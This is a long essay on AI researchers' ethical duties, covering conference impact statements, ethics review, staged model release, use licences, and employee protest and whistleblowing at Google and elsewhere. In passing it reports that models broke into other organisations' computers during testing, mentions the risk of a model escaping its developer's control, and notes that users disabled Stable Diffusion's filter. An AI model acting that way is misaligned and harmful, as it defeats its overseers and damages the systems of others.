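Even if she has the right idea of the good life, nobody elected her to impose it. This objection has most force when a few companies build the systems that everyone uses. VanderWeele and Teubner, for example, want developers to consider discontinuing all relational chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. They argue that these products may relieve loneliness for a while but probably make people less able to form relationships with one another. They may be right, but they also call for more research on the long-term effects, and a lonely adult might reasonably resent losing his chatbot before anyone has done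 it. (They disclose business interests of their own. VanderWeele has received consulting fees from a company called Gloo, and Teubner co-founded another, Filter Labs.)

Laukkonen and colleagues would let users decide, so that neither the company nor the government chooses the goal. A person could authorise a system to hold her to her long-term goals, for example by making her attempt an essay before it helps, and someone else could choose a system that simply obeys. But consent is a less convincing answer for children. In a survey that VanderWeele and Teubner cite, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Consent also doesn't cover effects on other people, such as a teenager whose friends now prefer to talk to their chatbots.

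The objection is mistaken because deciding what to work on is different from deciding what other people may have. A researcher who declines to build a companion chatbot has not forbidden anyone to use one, and nobody has a right to her labour. She also can't avoid choosing between values. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that even safety rules contain hidden values. For example, a model may refuse to help build a bomb but be allowed to help run a factory farm more efficiently, though many people think factory farms are wrong. A researcher who refuses to think about the good life will probably adopt the values of her funder, or of whoever designed the test she wants to score well on.

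### Training in ethics

Most machine learning researchers have never studied ethics, and some would probably be bad at it. A confident amateur might suppress useful research because of an imagined harm, or approve a dangerous project because she has filled in a form.

Much of what a researcher has to consider and disclose is technical. To warn people that her program can find somebody under a car, she needs to know how the program works, and a moral philosopher usually doesn't. Ethical training matters more when she has to weigh one group's safety against another's privacy, and she can ask for help with that. In *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022) separate the kinds of ethical issue that arise in such research and ask which mechanism suits each. This is more sensible than expecting every researcher to handle every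 ethical question alone. She can also leave some topics alone. Carlini says he doesn't know how to think about economics, so he does not plan to write about AI and jobs.

A researcher who says she lacks the training to judge the social effects of her work should be as hesitant to claim benefits as to discuss harms. In the sample that Birhane and colleagues studied, 32 papers mentioned a need in society, but only two mentioned possible harm. A lack of training probably doesn't explain that difference.

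Incentives are probably a bigger problem than ignorance. Scott and Jackson observe that the people who know a technology best are best placed to predict its misuse, but also have the most reason not to. It would be more useful for a researcher to show her plans to somebody whose career does not depend on them than to take a course in ethics, which will not change her incentives.

### Where the duty stops

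If researchers have a duty to promote flourishing, it may seem endless. There is probably always a more useful project, and a researcher who kept switching to it would never finish anything. She also has a family and may love her subject.

Philosophers have long distinguished strict duties, which we must meet on every occasion, from flexible ones, which leave us some choice about when and how to meet them. The duty not to be negligent about foreseeable harm is strict. The duty to promote flourishing is better understood as flexible, like the duty to give to charity. A person who gives nothing all her life has failed in her duty to give, but she does not fail in it every time she buys a coffee instead of donating.

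Carlini's behaviour suggests a reasonable limit on what to ask of a researcher. A few years ago, he spent almost all his time on topics such as fooling image classifiers. He now spends about half his time on risks he once regarded as science fiction, and continues some of his older work. He asks others to think about what they will do differently and to choose problems that suit them.

With modest changes, a field could do much more safety work without anyone making a sacrifice like Joseph Rotblat's. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, of whom 800 make models better and 200 work on safety, as in Carlini's generous count. If each of the 800 spent one day in five on risks, the time going into safety would rise from the equivalent of 200 researchers to 360, without anyone changing jobs. This overestimates the gain, because newcomers would be less productive at first.

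### Present and future harms

A researcher who decides to spend a day a week on risks still has to choose which ones. Some people think she should work on harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. Others are more worried that models might kill everyone.

Carlini compares people worried about AI's immediate harms and people worried about existential risk to protesters outside a coal power station. Some live next to it and complain about the soot, while others live far away and worry about the climate. Both have good reasons to want less coal burned. He disagrees with the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna, who write that AI safety researchers start from "fake scenarios". He also disagrees with the book by Narayanan and Kapoor, which warned readers not to let existential risk detract from more immediate harms. Kapoor has since said publicly that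 he regrets the word "detract".

Carlini's reason for refusing to choose between present and future harms is practical. He wants people who currently make models more capable to work on safety, and is not asking anyone to move from present harms to future ones. Researchers who switched between the two would also lose some of their skill. An expert on discrimination in hiring, for example, might contribute little to preventing a pandemic.

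This deals with the competition for researchers, but *AI Safety* (2024) also argues that companies could use the label "safe AI" for products that harm people by design, such as racist predictive policing or software that keeps gig workers' wages low. A system that is very unlikely to destroy humanity can still make a courier poor, and extra researchers will not help if everyone has agreed that such harm is not a safety problem. An account of flourishing does help, because financial security is one of its six domains. A system that impoverishes people therefore fails by that standard even if it passes every test for catastrophe.

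Carlini thinks the right balance depends on how capable models will become. If he knew that progress was about to stop, he would tell people not to work on the more speculative risks, but in November 2025 he did not know whether it would. Since then, models have broken into other organisations' computers while their makers were testing them, so some of what a sceptic might have called future harm has already happened. This makes the line between present and future harms a poor guide to what a researcher should study, though it does not show that models will kill everyone.

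The two aims could still conflict. Some people who fear extinction want every computer chip to report its computations to a government authority, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. Carlini says this would be reasonable if we were all going to die otherwise, but extremely heavy-handed if we were not. A researcher invited to design the reporting system would have to estimate the risk of extinction, because if it was very small, she would be building a surveillance system for little benefit.

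## Norms for papers, peer review and model release

Researchers who consider and disclose the effects of their work mostly do so voluntarily. Universities, conferences, funders and laboratories have tried to make this less optional, and they can put pressure on researchers at different stages. A funder can withhold money before a project starts, whereas a conference sees the paper only after the work is finished. A rule applied that late can easily change the paper without changing the system it describes.

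### What review boards leave out

American universities have ethics committees, called institutional review boards, which must approve most research on people before it begins. A board can demand changes or forbid the study. The system grew out of medical scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It therefore concentrates on protecting the people researchers study.

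The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a review board to decide whether the risks to subjects are reasonable, given the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that may result. But the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as one of the risks. The text gives effects on public policy as an example. The Justice Department has the same rule, according to the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations.

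A board can therefore count the value of new knowledge in a study's favour, but can't count the harm people might do with it against the study. Some researchers weigh their own work in the same lopsided way, but regulators require boards to do it. The regulators have a decent reason. A board may have as few as five members, and universities choose them for their knowledge of research and of subjects' rights, not for their ability to predict how an idea will spread. If members could reject a study for its possible effect on policy, they could block research because they disliked its likely conclusions.

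In *The protection of non subjects from research harm*, SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on research ethics, recommends that review boards try to reduce research-related risks to living people who are not subjects. The committee does not think worries about "mission creep" justify ignoring those risks. Its recommendation would help a pedestrian who wanders into a trial of a self-driving car, but probably not a man whom the police wrongly arrest because of a program based on a method published five years earlier.

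The dispute over Speech2Face illustrates what boards can miss. In *Speech2Face*, Oh, Dekel and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on millions of internet videos to produce a picture of a speaker's face from a short voice recording. The pictures captured attributes such as age, gender and ethnicity. The paper describes the work as "a purely academic investigation" but includes a section on ethics. *Reconstructing faces from voices* (2019) reports a similar system, which produced faces that were clearly not the speakers' own but tended to match their gender and ethnicity.

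The journalist Matthew Hutson recounts the dispute in *Who Should Stop Unethical A.I.?*, which The New Yorker published in 2021. He saw a poster about Speech2Face at a computer-vision conference in June 2019 and was not very impressed, since a casual listener could guess as much about a speaker. That December he saw a similar project at the NeurIPS conference, and that project started a long argument on Twitter. Alex Hanna, a trans woman who was then a sociologist at Google, called the research transphobic because it tied people's identity to their biology. She thought nobody should be doing it. Others suggested it might help identify criminals, or asked whether anyone could or should stop a line of science. One wondered whether conferences or funders should have ethics boards.

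An ordinary review board would probably not have settled any of this. The speakers had already put their voices and faces on the internet, and federal rules exempt much research that uses publicly available information. The rules also generally don't apply to research that a company funds itself. Even in a full review, the board would have had to disregard what the police or an advertiser might later do with the method. A defender can say that the critics exaggerated, because the program adds little to what a listener can already guess, but a listener can't guess the ethnicity of a million callers in an afternoon. Someone should have considered both points before the researchers did the work, but nobody was responsible for doing so.

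### Impact statements and checklists

In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018), Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues argued that peer reviewers should expect every paper to discuss its likely negative effects on society as well as the positive ones. Reviewers already read the papers and decide which ones a conference accepts, so they could enforce this without a new law or committee.

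In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. For very theoretical papers, researchers could write that the statement was not applicable. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics experts to look at.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers opted out, but 74 statements were ambiguous. The figure would be about 7% if none of these counted as opting out, and about 11% if all of them did.

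Opting out of writing a statement was much more common for theory papers (25%) than for papers on applications (2%), as one would hope. It is more surprising that three-quarters of the theorists wrote one though they were allowed not to. Computer-vision papers, whose methods often appear in surveillance patents, had statements averaging 166 words, slightly below the conference average, while those in health papers averaged 265.

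Authors also tended to dwell on the benefits. An average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and twice as many synonyms of "strength" as of "limitation". Word counts are a crude measure, since one sentence about genocide may matter more than four about convenience. To learn what the statements contained, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They sorted the statements by the areas discussed, such as bias, labour, privacy and the environment, by how specific and certain the authors were, and by the recommendations for preventing harm.

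None of this shows whether the requirement changed any research. Authors wrote the statements after their experiments, so the immediate effect was on the paper. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors had thought hard about the task, and a few of them may have chosen their next project differently as a result, but nobody could detect that from the statements alone.

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. They said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One item asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, which they could do anywhere in the paper.

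The main conferences have different rules for 2026. NeurIPS (2026) still uses a checklist, while ICML requires a separate impact statement. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover the processing of human language, share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review and use its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*.

| | NeurIPS | ICML | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
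| **What authors provide** | Checklist answers; no separate section needed | A separate statement at the end of the paper | Checklist answers, and a discussion somewhere in the paper |
| **Least they can write about harm** | "No" or "N/A", with a reason | Two stock sentences, copied from the conference website | "No", with a reason |
| **Consequence of writing the least** | Usually none | None, unless a reviewer flags the paper | None, if the reason is adequate; rejection without review for systematically skipping questions |

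ICML's stock sentences are close to an official disclaimer. Authors who use them acknowledge that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warn that ethics reviewers will see the statement if somebody flags the paper. Two sentences are probably enough for a paper that proves a slightly better bound on an algorithm, but an author who has never considered the consequences can paste in the same two.

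A checklist also makes it easy to treat the question about broader impacts as paperwork. *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step* (2026), a paper on optimisation theory, answers "N/A" and offers to add a discussion "if required by venue policy". *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No", because the introduction mentions a benefit but the authors considered no harms. Two theoretical papers can't show how common such answers are, and a longer discussion in either might have been filler. A frank "No" is also more useful than an invented risk. The "N/A" answer is odd because it makes the discussion depend on the conference's policy instead of on whether the work has any effects.

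*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reports that researchers in that field rarely write ethics statements, and that those who do often fail to engage with the ethics of their own work. It says long checklists make ethics look like bureaucracy, and suggests asking for the statement a week before the paper is due. The extra week might improve the writing, but it is too short for researchers to collect different data.

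The ACL has done the most to make checklist answers useful. Its conferences have published each accepted paper's checklist with the paper since EMNLP 2025, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Authors must consider harm from a system that works as intended, as well as harm from errors and misuse. Under the guidelines, approval from a review board doesn't excuse them from discussing effects on society, which directly addresses the gap in the federal rules.

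### When a reviewer raises an ethical concern

The NeurIPS code of ethics excludes research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. At both NeurIPS and ICML, reviewers can send a paper to an ethics committee. The committee can comment on the paper but not reject it, though the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

A ban on a topic can change what people build, since someone who wants a NeurIPS paper may choose another subject. But the phrase "primary goal" is easy to get around. A researcher can describe a method for aiming at vehicles as a method for detecting objects, and may even believe it. The code also has a line against using surveillance to predict gender or race, which seems to cover Speech2Face. Its makers could reply that they were studying public videos, not watching anyone.

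Rejection doesn't stop a paper from spreading. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers online before submitting them, so by the time the chairs decide, anyone who wants to misuse the method may have read about it. A conference can deny a researcher prestige, which matters a great deal to a doctoral student looking for a job but less to a company that can announce a model on its own website, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

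The best evidence on whether ethical concerns change research comes from ICLR, a large conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged for ethics, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 of these and compared each with the original to see what the authors had done about the concern.

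| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a new paragraph on harm | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In the last group, authors made real changes, such as removing details that identified people, obtaining consent, testing for safety or restricting access to their data. In the other groups, the work stayed the same, whatever the authors had promised the reviewers. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 cases closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. One author they interviewed described peer review as "really about an editorial process". Only three of the 25 people they invited agreed to talk, so the interviews can help explain the pattern but can't show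 how many researchers feel this way.

The 17% figure could be too high, because some authors may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag, and the study has no comparison with unflagged papers. It could also be too low, because the study leaves out papers that the conference accepted after the authors had made changes, as well as projects that researchers gave up because of the criticism. The study has no later version of 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. If researchers had dropped just 100 of those projects because of the flag, the share of projects it affected would rise from 17% to 32%. A reviewer can also be wrong, in which case the right response is to change nothing.

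Even so, these results suggest that reviewers don't steer much research. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags, so that they can't escape a concern by trying another conference. They also recommend an ethics review before the main work begins, which would probably do more, because the authors could still change their plans easily.

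### Money that waits for a plan

Stanford University has tried an early review of this kind. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues describe their process in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). HHS's rules allow university officials to review, and even turn down, research that a board has approved, so a university can ask about downstream use in a separate process.

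Researchers who apply for a grant from a participating programme must submit a statement with their proposal, describing the risks the project poses to society, to groups within society and to the world, and committing to ways of reducing them. The programme judges the proposals on merit as usual. A panel of academics from several disciplines then reads the likely winners' statements and may ask for a better plan or a conversation. Researchers don't receive the money until they have completed the process.

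If the program for finding people in drone video went through this review, for example, a panellist might ask why the training images should include people who are hiding. The researcher could leave them out without redoing any work, since she would not have collected any images yet. A NeurIPS reviewer who asked the same question a year later would be asking her to repeat her experiments.

In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals to one of Stanford's AI grant programmes. The concerns it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In a survey of researchers who had gone through the process, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

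This 58% and the 17% from ICLR measure different things. Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers, whereas Stanford's researchers were reporting on themselves, to colleagues at the university that paid them. "Influenced" might mean one extra conversation. Their willingness to return is more impressive, because academics do not usually seek out extra paperwork. Of the norms for academic research, this one seems most likely to change what people build, because it applies before they have built anything.

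The process is also limited because it depends on applicants needing the grant, and a company that trains a model with its own money doesn't need one. Such a panel therefore never reviews the most compute-intensive systems unless a company sets up its own panel and lets it delay a budget.

### Staged release and graded access

Once a model exists, its makers can still decide who gets it and when. OpenAI introduced staged release with GPT-2. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Irene Solaiman and her colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the delays gave other people time to prepare for the next version.

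During those nine months OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, though the company did not consider this accurate enough to rely on alone. In November it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Perhaps the delay had helped, or perhaps GPT-2 had never been very dangerous, as critics who accused OpenAI of seeking publicity believed. Staged release left the model unchanged, but it led people to build a defence that they might not have built otherwise.

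A laboratory can impose a staged release only on itself, and staging works only while nobody else has a similar model. The students at Brown who made their own copy of GPT-2 broke no rule. Staging also does little good if the laboratory decides beforehand to release every version on schedule, whatever the test results.

Under graded access, a laboratory lets some people see or use more of a system than others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from a model kept entirely inside the company to one whose weights, code and data are all public. The levels in between include models the public can use through a website, models programmers can connect to their own software, and models people can download without everything used to make them. The levels differ mainly in who can enforce limits after release.

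| What outsiders receive | Who can enforce limits on use | What they can still do after misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model on the developer's computers | The developer | Close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model |
| Weights, for applicants whom the developer approves | The developer until it sends the file, then courts | Sue the applicant who leaked it, if anyone can find out who that was |
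| Public weights with a licence that forbids some uses | The licensor through the courts, and websites that host copies | Sue a known violator, or remove one site's copies |
| Public weights without such a licence | Police and regulators, under general law | Prosecute the user |

Of the release options, hosting most clearly changes what a company builds. To control how a hosted model is used, the company has to build filters, monitoring and some way to investigate accounts. Critics can then ask whether these work. But the company is enforcing its own rules against paying customers, and it may be reluctant to lose them.

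Approving applicants one by one is a compromise that depends on every applicant keeping the model's files secret. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the anonymous forum 4chan. Meta could no longer control who had the models, although it could still threaten legal action against people who distributed copies. Users can also remove safeguards built into the software. People who downloaded Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, could turn off its filter for sexual images by editing a little code.

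### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer who publishes the weights can still attach conditions. Ordinary open-source licences let people use software for anything, but a behavioural-use licence prohibits certain uses. Danish Contractor and his colleagues argue for such licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022). The licence for BLOOM, a language model that a large international collaboration released in 2022, forbids using the model to give medical advice or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who distributes an adapted version has to apply the same restrictions.

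These licences have become common. Daniel McDuff and his colleagues, writing about how to standardise them, estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories used one by the end of 2023. But that figure only measures adoption by developers, many of whom probably chose a licence from a menu. It doesn't measure how many users have given up a project because a licence forbade it.

A developer who has published her model's weights usually can't see who violates the licence, and the licence is unlikely to deter a fraudster, who is already breaking a more serious law. If she identifies a violator, she has to sue him, possibly in another country, and a court might decide that copyright doesn't protect weights because a machine produced them. A volunteer who has given her model away is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit.

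The licences work better on people with something to lose. A hospital's lawyers will probably not approve a product that violates the licence of the model it uses, and an engineer at a surveillance company can point to the licence when arguing for a different model. A website that hosts models can also remove one that breaks its rules. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on one of 4chan's most hateful boards. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times, and they could keep their copies.

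A licence can sometimes prevent a respectable company from building a harmful product, but it does very little to stop criminals. A developer who expects criminal misuse should not publish the weights and rely on the licence to prevent it.

### Academic freedom and openness

Defenders of academic freedom object that these norms give a few people power over what everyone else may study. Reviewers already disagree about a paper's quality, and they may disagree even more about whether it benefits society. If a researcher's conclusions are unpopular, her critics could use supposed risks as a pretext for opposing her work. NeurIPS, for example, strongly discourages work that "could be used to deny people rights to privacy", wording that an unfriendly reviewer could apply to nearly any paper about cameras.

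One reply is that most of the norms only require researchers to write something, and that freedom of research doesn't exempt them from describing risks, just as it doesn't exempt them from describing methods. This is right about disclosure, but it doesn't cover a ban on a topic or a panel that withholds a grant. Defenders of those measures usually say that nobody has a right to a place at a particular conference, and that a rejected author can put her paper online. That is true, but because rejected papers can still be published online, conferences have little effect on misuse. If the largest conferences all adopted the same ban, rejection would be much more effective against misuse, but it would also be a much greater threat to research freedom.

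It therefore makes sense to keep the grounds for rejection narrow and to give authors written reasons they can answer. NeurIPS does part of this by letting authors respond to the ethics reviewers, who cannot reject a paper themselves. An early review like Stanford's is less of a threat when the panel asks how the researcher will reduce a risk instead of whether anyone should study the subject. But a panel that only asks for improvements may let through a project that nobody should carry out.

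The argument for openness is that secrecy also does harm. Outsiders can't check a company's claims about a model they can't examine, and universities that can't afford to train a model depend on others to publish theirs. In its code, NeurIPS asks authors to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, but it also expects them to provide enough information for others to reproduce the results, which may include the weights.

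People who favour openness often compare AI to computer security, where researchers publish flaws so that companies can fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that this comparison can mislead. A company can fix a software flaw within days and send the fix to everyone. But people's tendency to believe a realistic fake voice on the telephone may take years to fix, or may not be fixable at all. Publication helps defenders most when they can act on it quickly, so openness is a good policy for many models but a bad one for a few.

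Graded access can also provide some of the benefits of openness. For example, a laboratory could let universities study a model on its own computers without giving anyone a copy. But the laboratory would then choose who gets access, and it has an obvious reason to turn away the researchers most likely to embarrass it. An independent body could choose them instead, under published criteria and with a deadline for each decision. The graduate students who couldn't get access to GPT-2 could have appealed to such a body, and would perhaps have had less reason to build and publish their own copy.

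## Refusal, protest and whistleblowing in AI laboratories

Review panels and access rules help only if somebody with authority adopts them. A researcher who thinks her employer is ignoring a serious danger has to decide for herself whether to decline a task, object within the company, organise with colleagues, tell outsiders what she knows, or resign.

For *It's About Power* (2023), David Gray Widder and his colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21, across five continents. Some worried about a single bug, others about military work or surveillance, and a few about whether their industry should exist. They noticed problems easily, which is the skill ethics courses usually teach, but had trouble doing anything about them because they could not afford to lose their jobs or because their employers had reasons to carry on. The study shows that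 even well-paid engineers often lack the power to act on their concerns. It can't show how common such concerns are, because people who answer a survey about them probably have some.

| | Likely cost to her | How it could change the outcome | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decline a task** | A duller project or a worse review | Delays the work, especially if few people can do it | A colleague does it instead |
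| **Object internally** | Time, and a name for being difficult | Gives managers a fact or an option they lacked | Nobody has to answer her |
| **Organise** | Possible dismissal, though numbers give some protection | Makes managers fear for recruitment and reputation | The company can bear the loss |
| **Disclose** | Her career, and perhaps a lawsuit | Lets regulators, customers or voters act | The danger is legal, or nobody outside can stop it |
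| **Resign** | Salary, unvested shares and influence inside | Takes away her skill and frees her to speak | The company replaces her |

### Declining the work

In 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that isolates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed it to compete for classified military contracts. Bloomberg reported in June that management had postponed the feature. The engineers were influential and refused together, so managers could not simply give the task to a colleague. The refusal only delayed the work, however, as Google has since built such systems.

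As an academic, Joseph Redmon could choose his subject more freely than most employees. He created YOLO, a fast program for detecting objects in images, and gave it away. In a 2018 paper on its third version, he and Ali Farhadi joked uneasily about what the military and large technology companies would do with such detectors, and disclosed that the US Navy's research office and Google had funded him. In February 2020, during a Twitter discussion of the new broader impact statements at NeurIPS, Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. He had loved the work, but could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy.

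Other researchers published YOLOv4 two months later, and a company released YOLOv5 that June, roughly as the replaceability argument predicts. Redmon also couldn't take back the versions he had already published. He would have had more influence by stopping before the first version in 2015, though a rival method appeared within about six months of it. His decision therefore can't have reduced military use of object detection much. It may have persuaded other researchers to think about their own subjects, a kind of side effect that Jonathan Glover wanted scientists to count, but nobody has measured this.

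### Objecting from inside Google DeepMind

In early 2026, Google was negotiating with the Pentagon over the use of its Gemini models on classified networks. Alex Turner, who worked on AI alignment at Google DeepMind, recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published that July, how he tried to stop or limit the deal. He wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts in his own time, and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. He took his case to Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, and turned to the CEO when nobody else was responding. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. By Turner's account, nobody evaluated the framework, and Google signed the contract.

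Turner considers the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his terms anyway, which is plausible because the government had just punished another company for insisting on limits. But managers who study a proposal and reject it can at least give reasons, which the employee can then answer or accept. Google's managers might describe these conversations differently. If Turner's account is right, though, he put a great deal of effort into objecting internally and changed nothing, even though he had expertise, a written proposal and access to senior people.

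### Project Maven and the protest of 2026

Google's staff had been more successful in 2018. About 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. This is the clearest case of AI workers changing what their company did. But the programme continued. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over the contract, according to Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l'usage militaire de son IA* (2026). Google gradually rebuilt its relationship with the Pentagon, and in February 2025 it removed the promise from its principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI.

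The dispute returned in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei insisted on safeguards against lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal departments to stop using its chatbot, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI signed its own classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

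On 27 April, more than 560 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The number of signers soon passed 600 and included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents. DeepMind staff coordinated the letter, and about two-fifths of the signers worked in Google's AI division. The signers wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses (Financial Express, *'We call on you, Sundar'*, 2026).

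Their argument depended on the fact that Google would see neither the requests nor the answers on a military network with no internet connection. A contract forbidding certain uses would therefore be about as hard to enforce as a licence on weights that a laboratory has uploaded.

Google signed the agreement within hours of receiving the letter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". It rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The letter's signers can't take credit for the limits, because Google had reportedly proposed similar ones before they sent it.

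The protest of 2026 was much smaller than the one over Maven. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and has more than twice as many now, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to less than 0.4%. Clubic reports that a third of the signers in 2026 asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals. They had some reason to, since Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Pichai could also see how Anthropic had suffered for refusing. The letter also arrived on the day the deal was signed, too late to affect the negotiations. Two cases are not enough to tell which of these differences was decisive.

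Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think that forming a union may be the most important step for researchers in industry. A union could help with some of these problems because it can raise an objection before a contract is ready and defend members who object, but it can't do much if most of its members want the contract.

Several people then left. A Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, as Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October, while the Pentagon agreement was still in force. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, explains that she had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently. She stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. In her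 resignation letter, she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm. The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

### What researchers think of military work

The people who protest may not share their colleagues' views. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only about 20% strongly opposed work on military surveillance, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

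Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States at about the same time. Around three-quarters were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Those who were reluctant mostly disliked not knowing how the Pentagon would use their work. The sample was small. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT and the disputes of 2026, so opinion may have changed a lot.

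If the surveys are still roughly right, most researchers object to some military uses but not to the military itself. A contract that allows any lawful use of a model on a classified network is difficult for them, because it may cover both logistics and targeting, and they will not learn which one their model is used for. An employee who would gladly help deliver spare parts can reasonably refuse an agreement under which she cannot find out whether she is doing so.

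### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and to tolerate public disclosure when other routes had failed.

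The letter followed press reports that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI abandoned the practice in May 2024, before the letter appeared, so the letter can't be credited with the change, though one signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had helped to expose the practice by refusing to make the promise. The letter's lasting contribution was probably its argument that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas much of what the signers feared was legal.

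### What the law protects

California legislators partly accepted this argument the following year, when they passed SB 53, a law on the safety of the largest AI models.

| | Who has protection | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026 | Employees of large-model developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with power to act |
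| **US federal securities law** | Mainly employees of listed companies, and people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Fraud against investors and violations of securities rules | The SEC and, in some cases, other authorities or a supervisor |
| **EU Whistleblower Directive**, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Violations of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |

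SB 53 is the only one of these that clearly protects someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, but it defines the danger narrowly. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. Suppose a tester finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The law protects her if she tells the attorney general, but it doesn't protect a data engineer who hears about the finding from a colleague, because managing such risks is not the engineer's job. The engineer would have to rely on an older California law, which requires her to have reason to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. SB 53 protects neither of them for telling a journalist.

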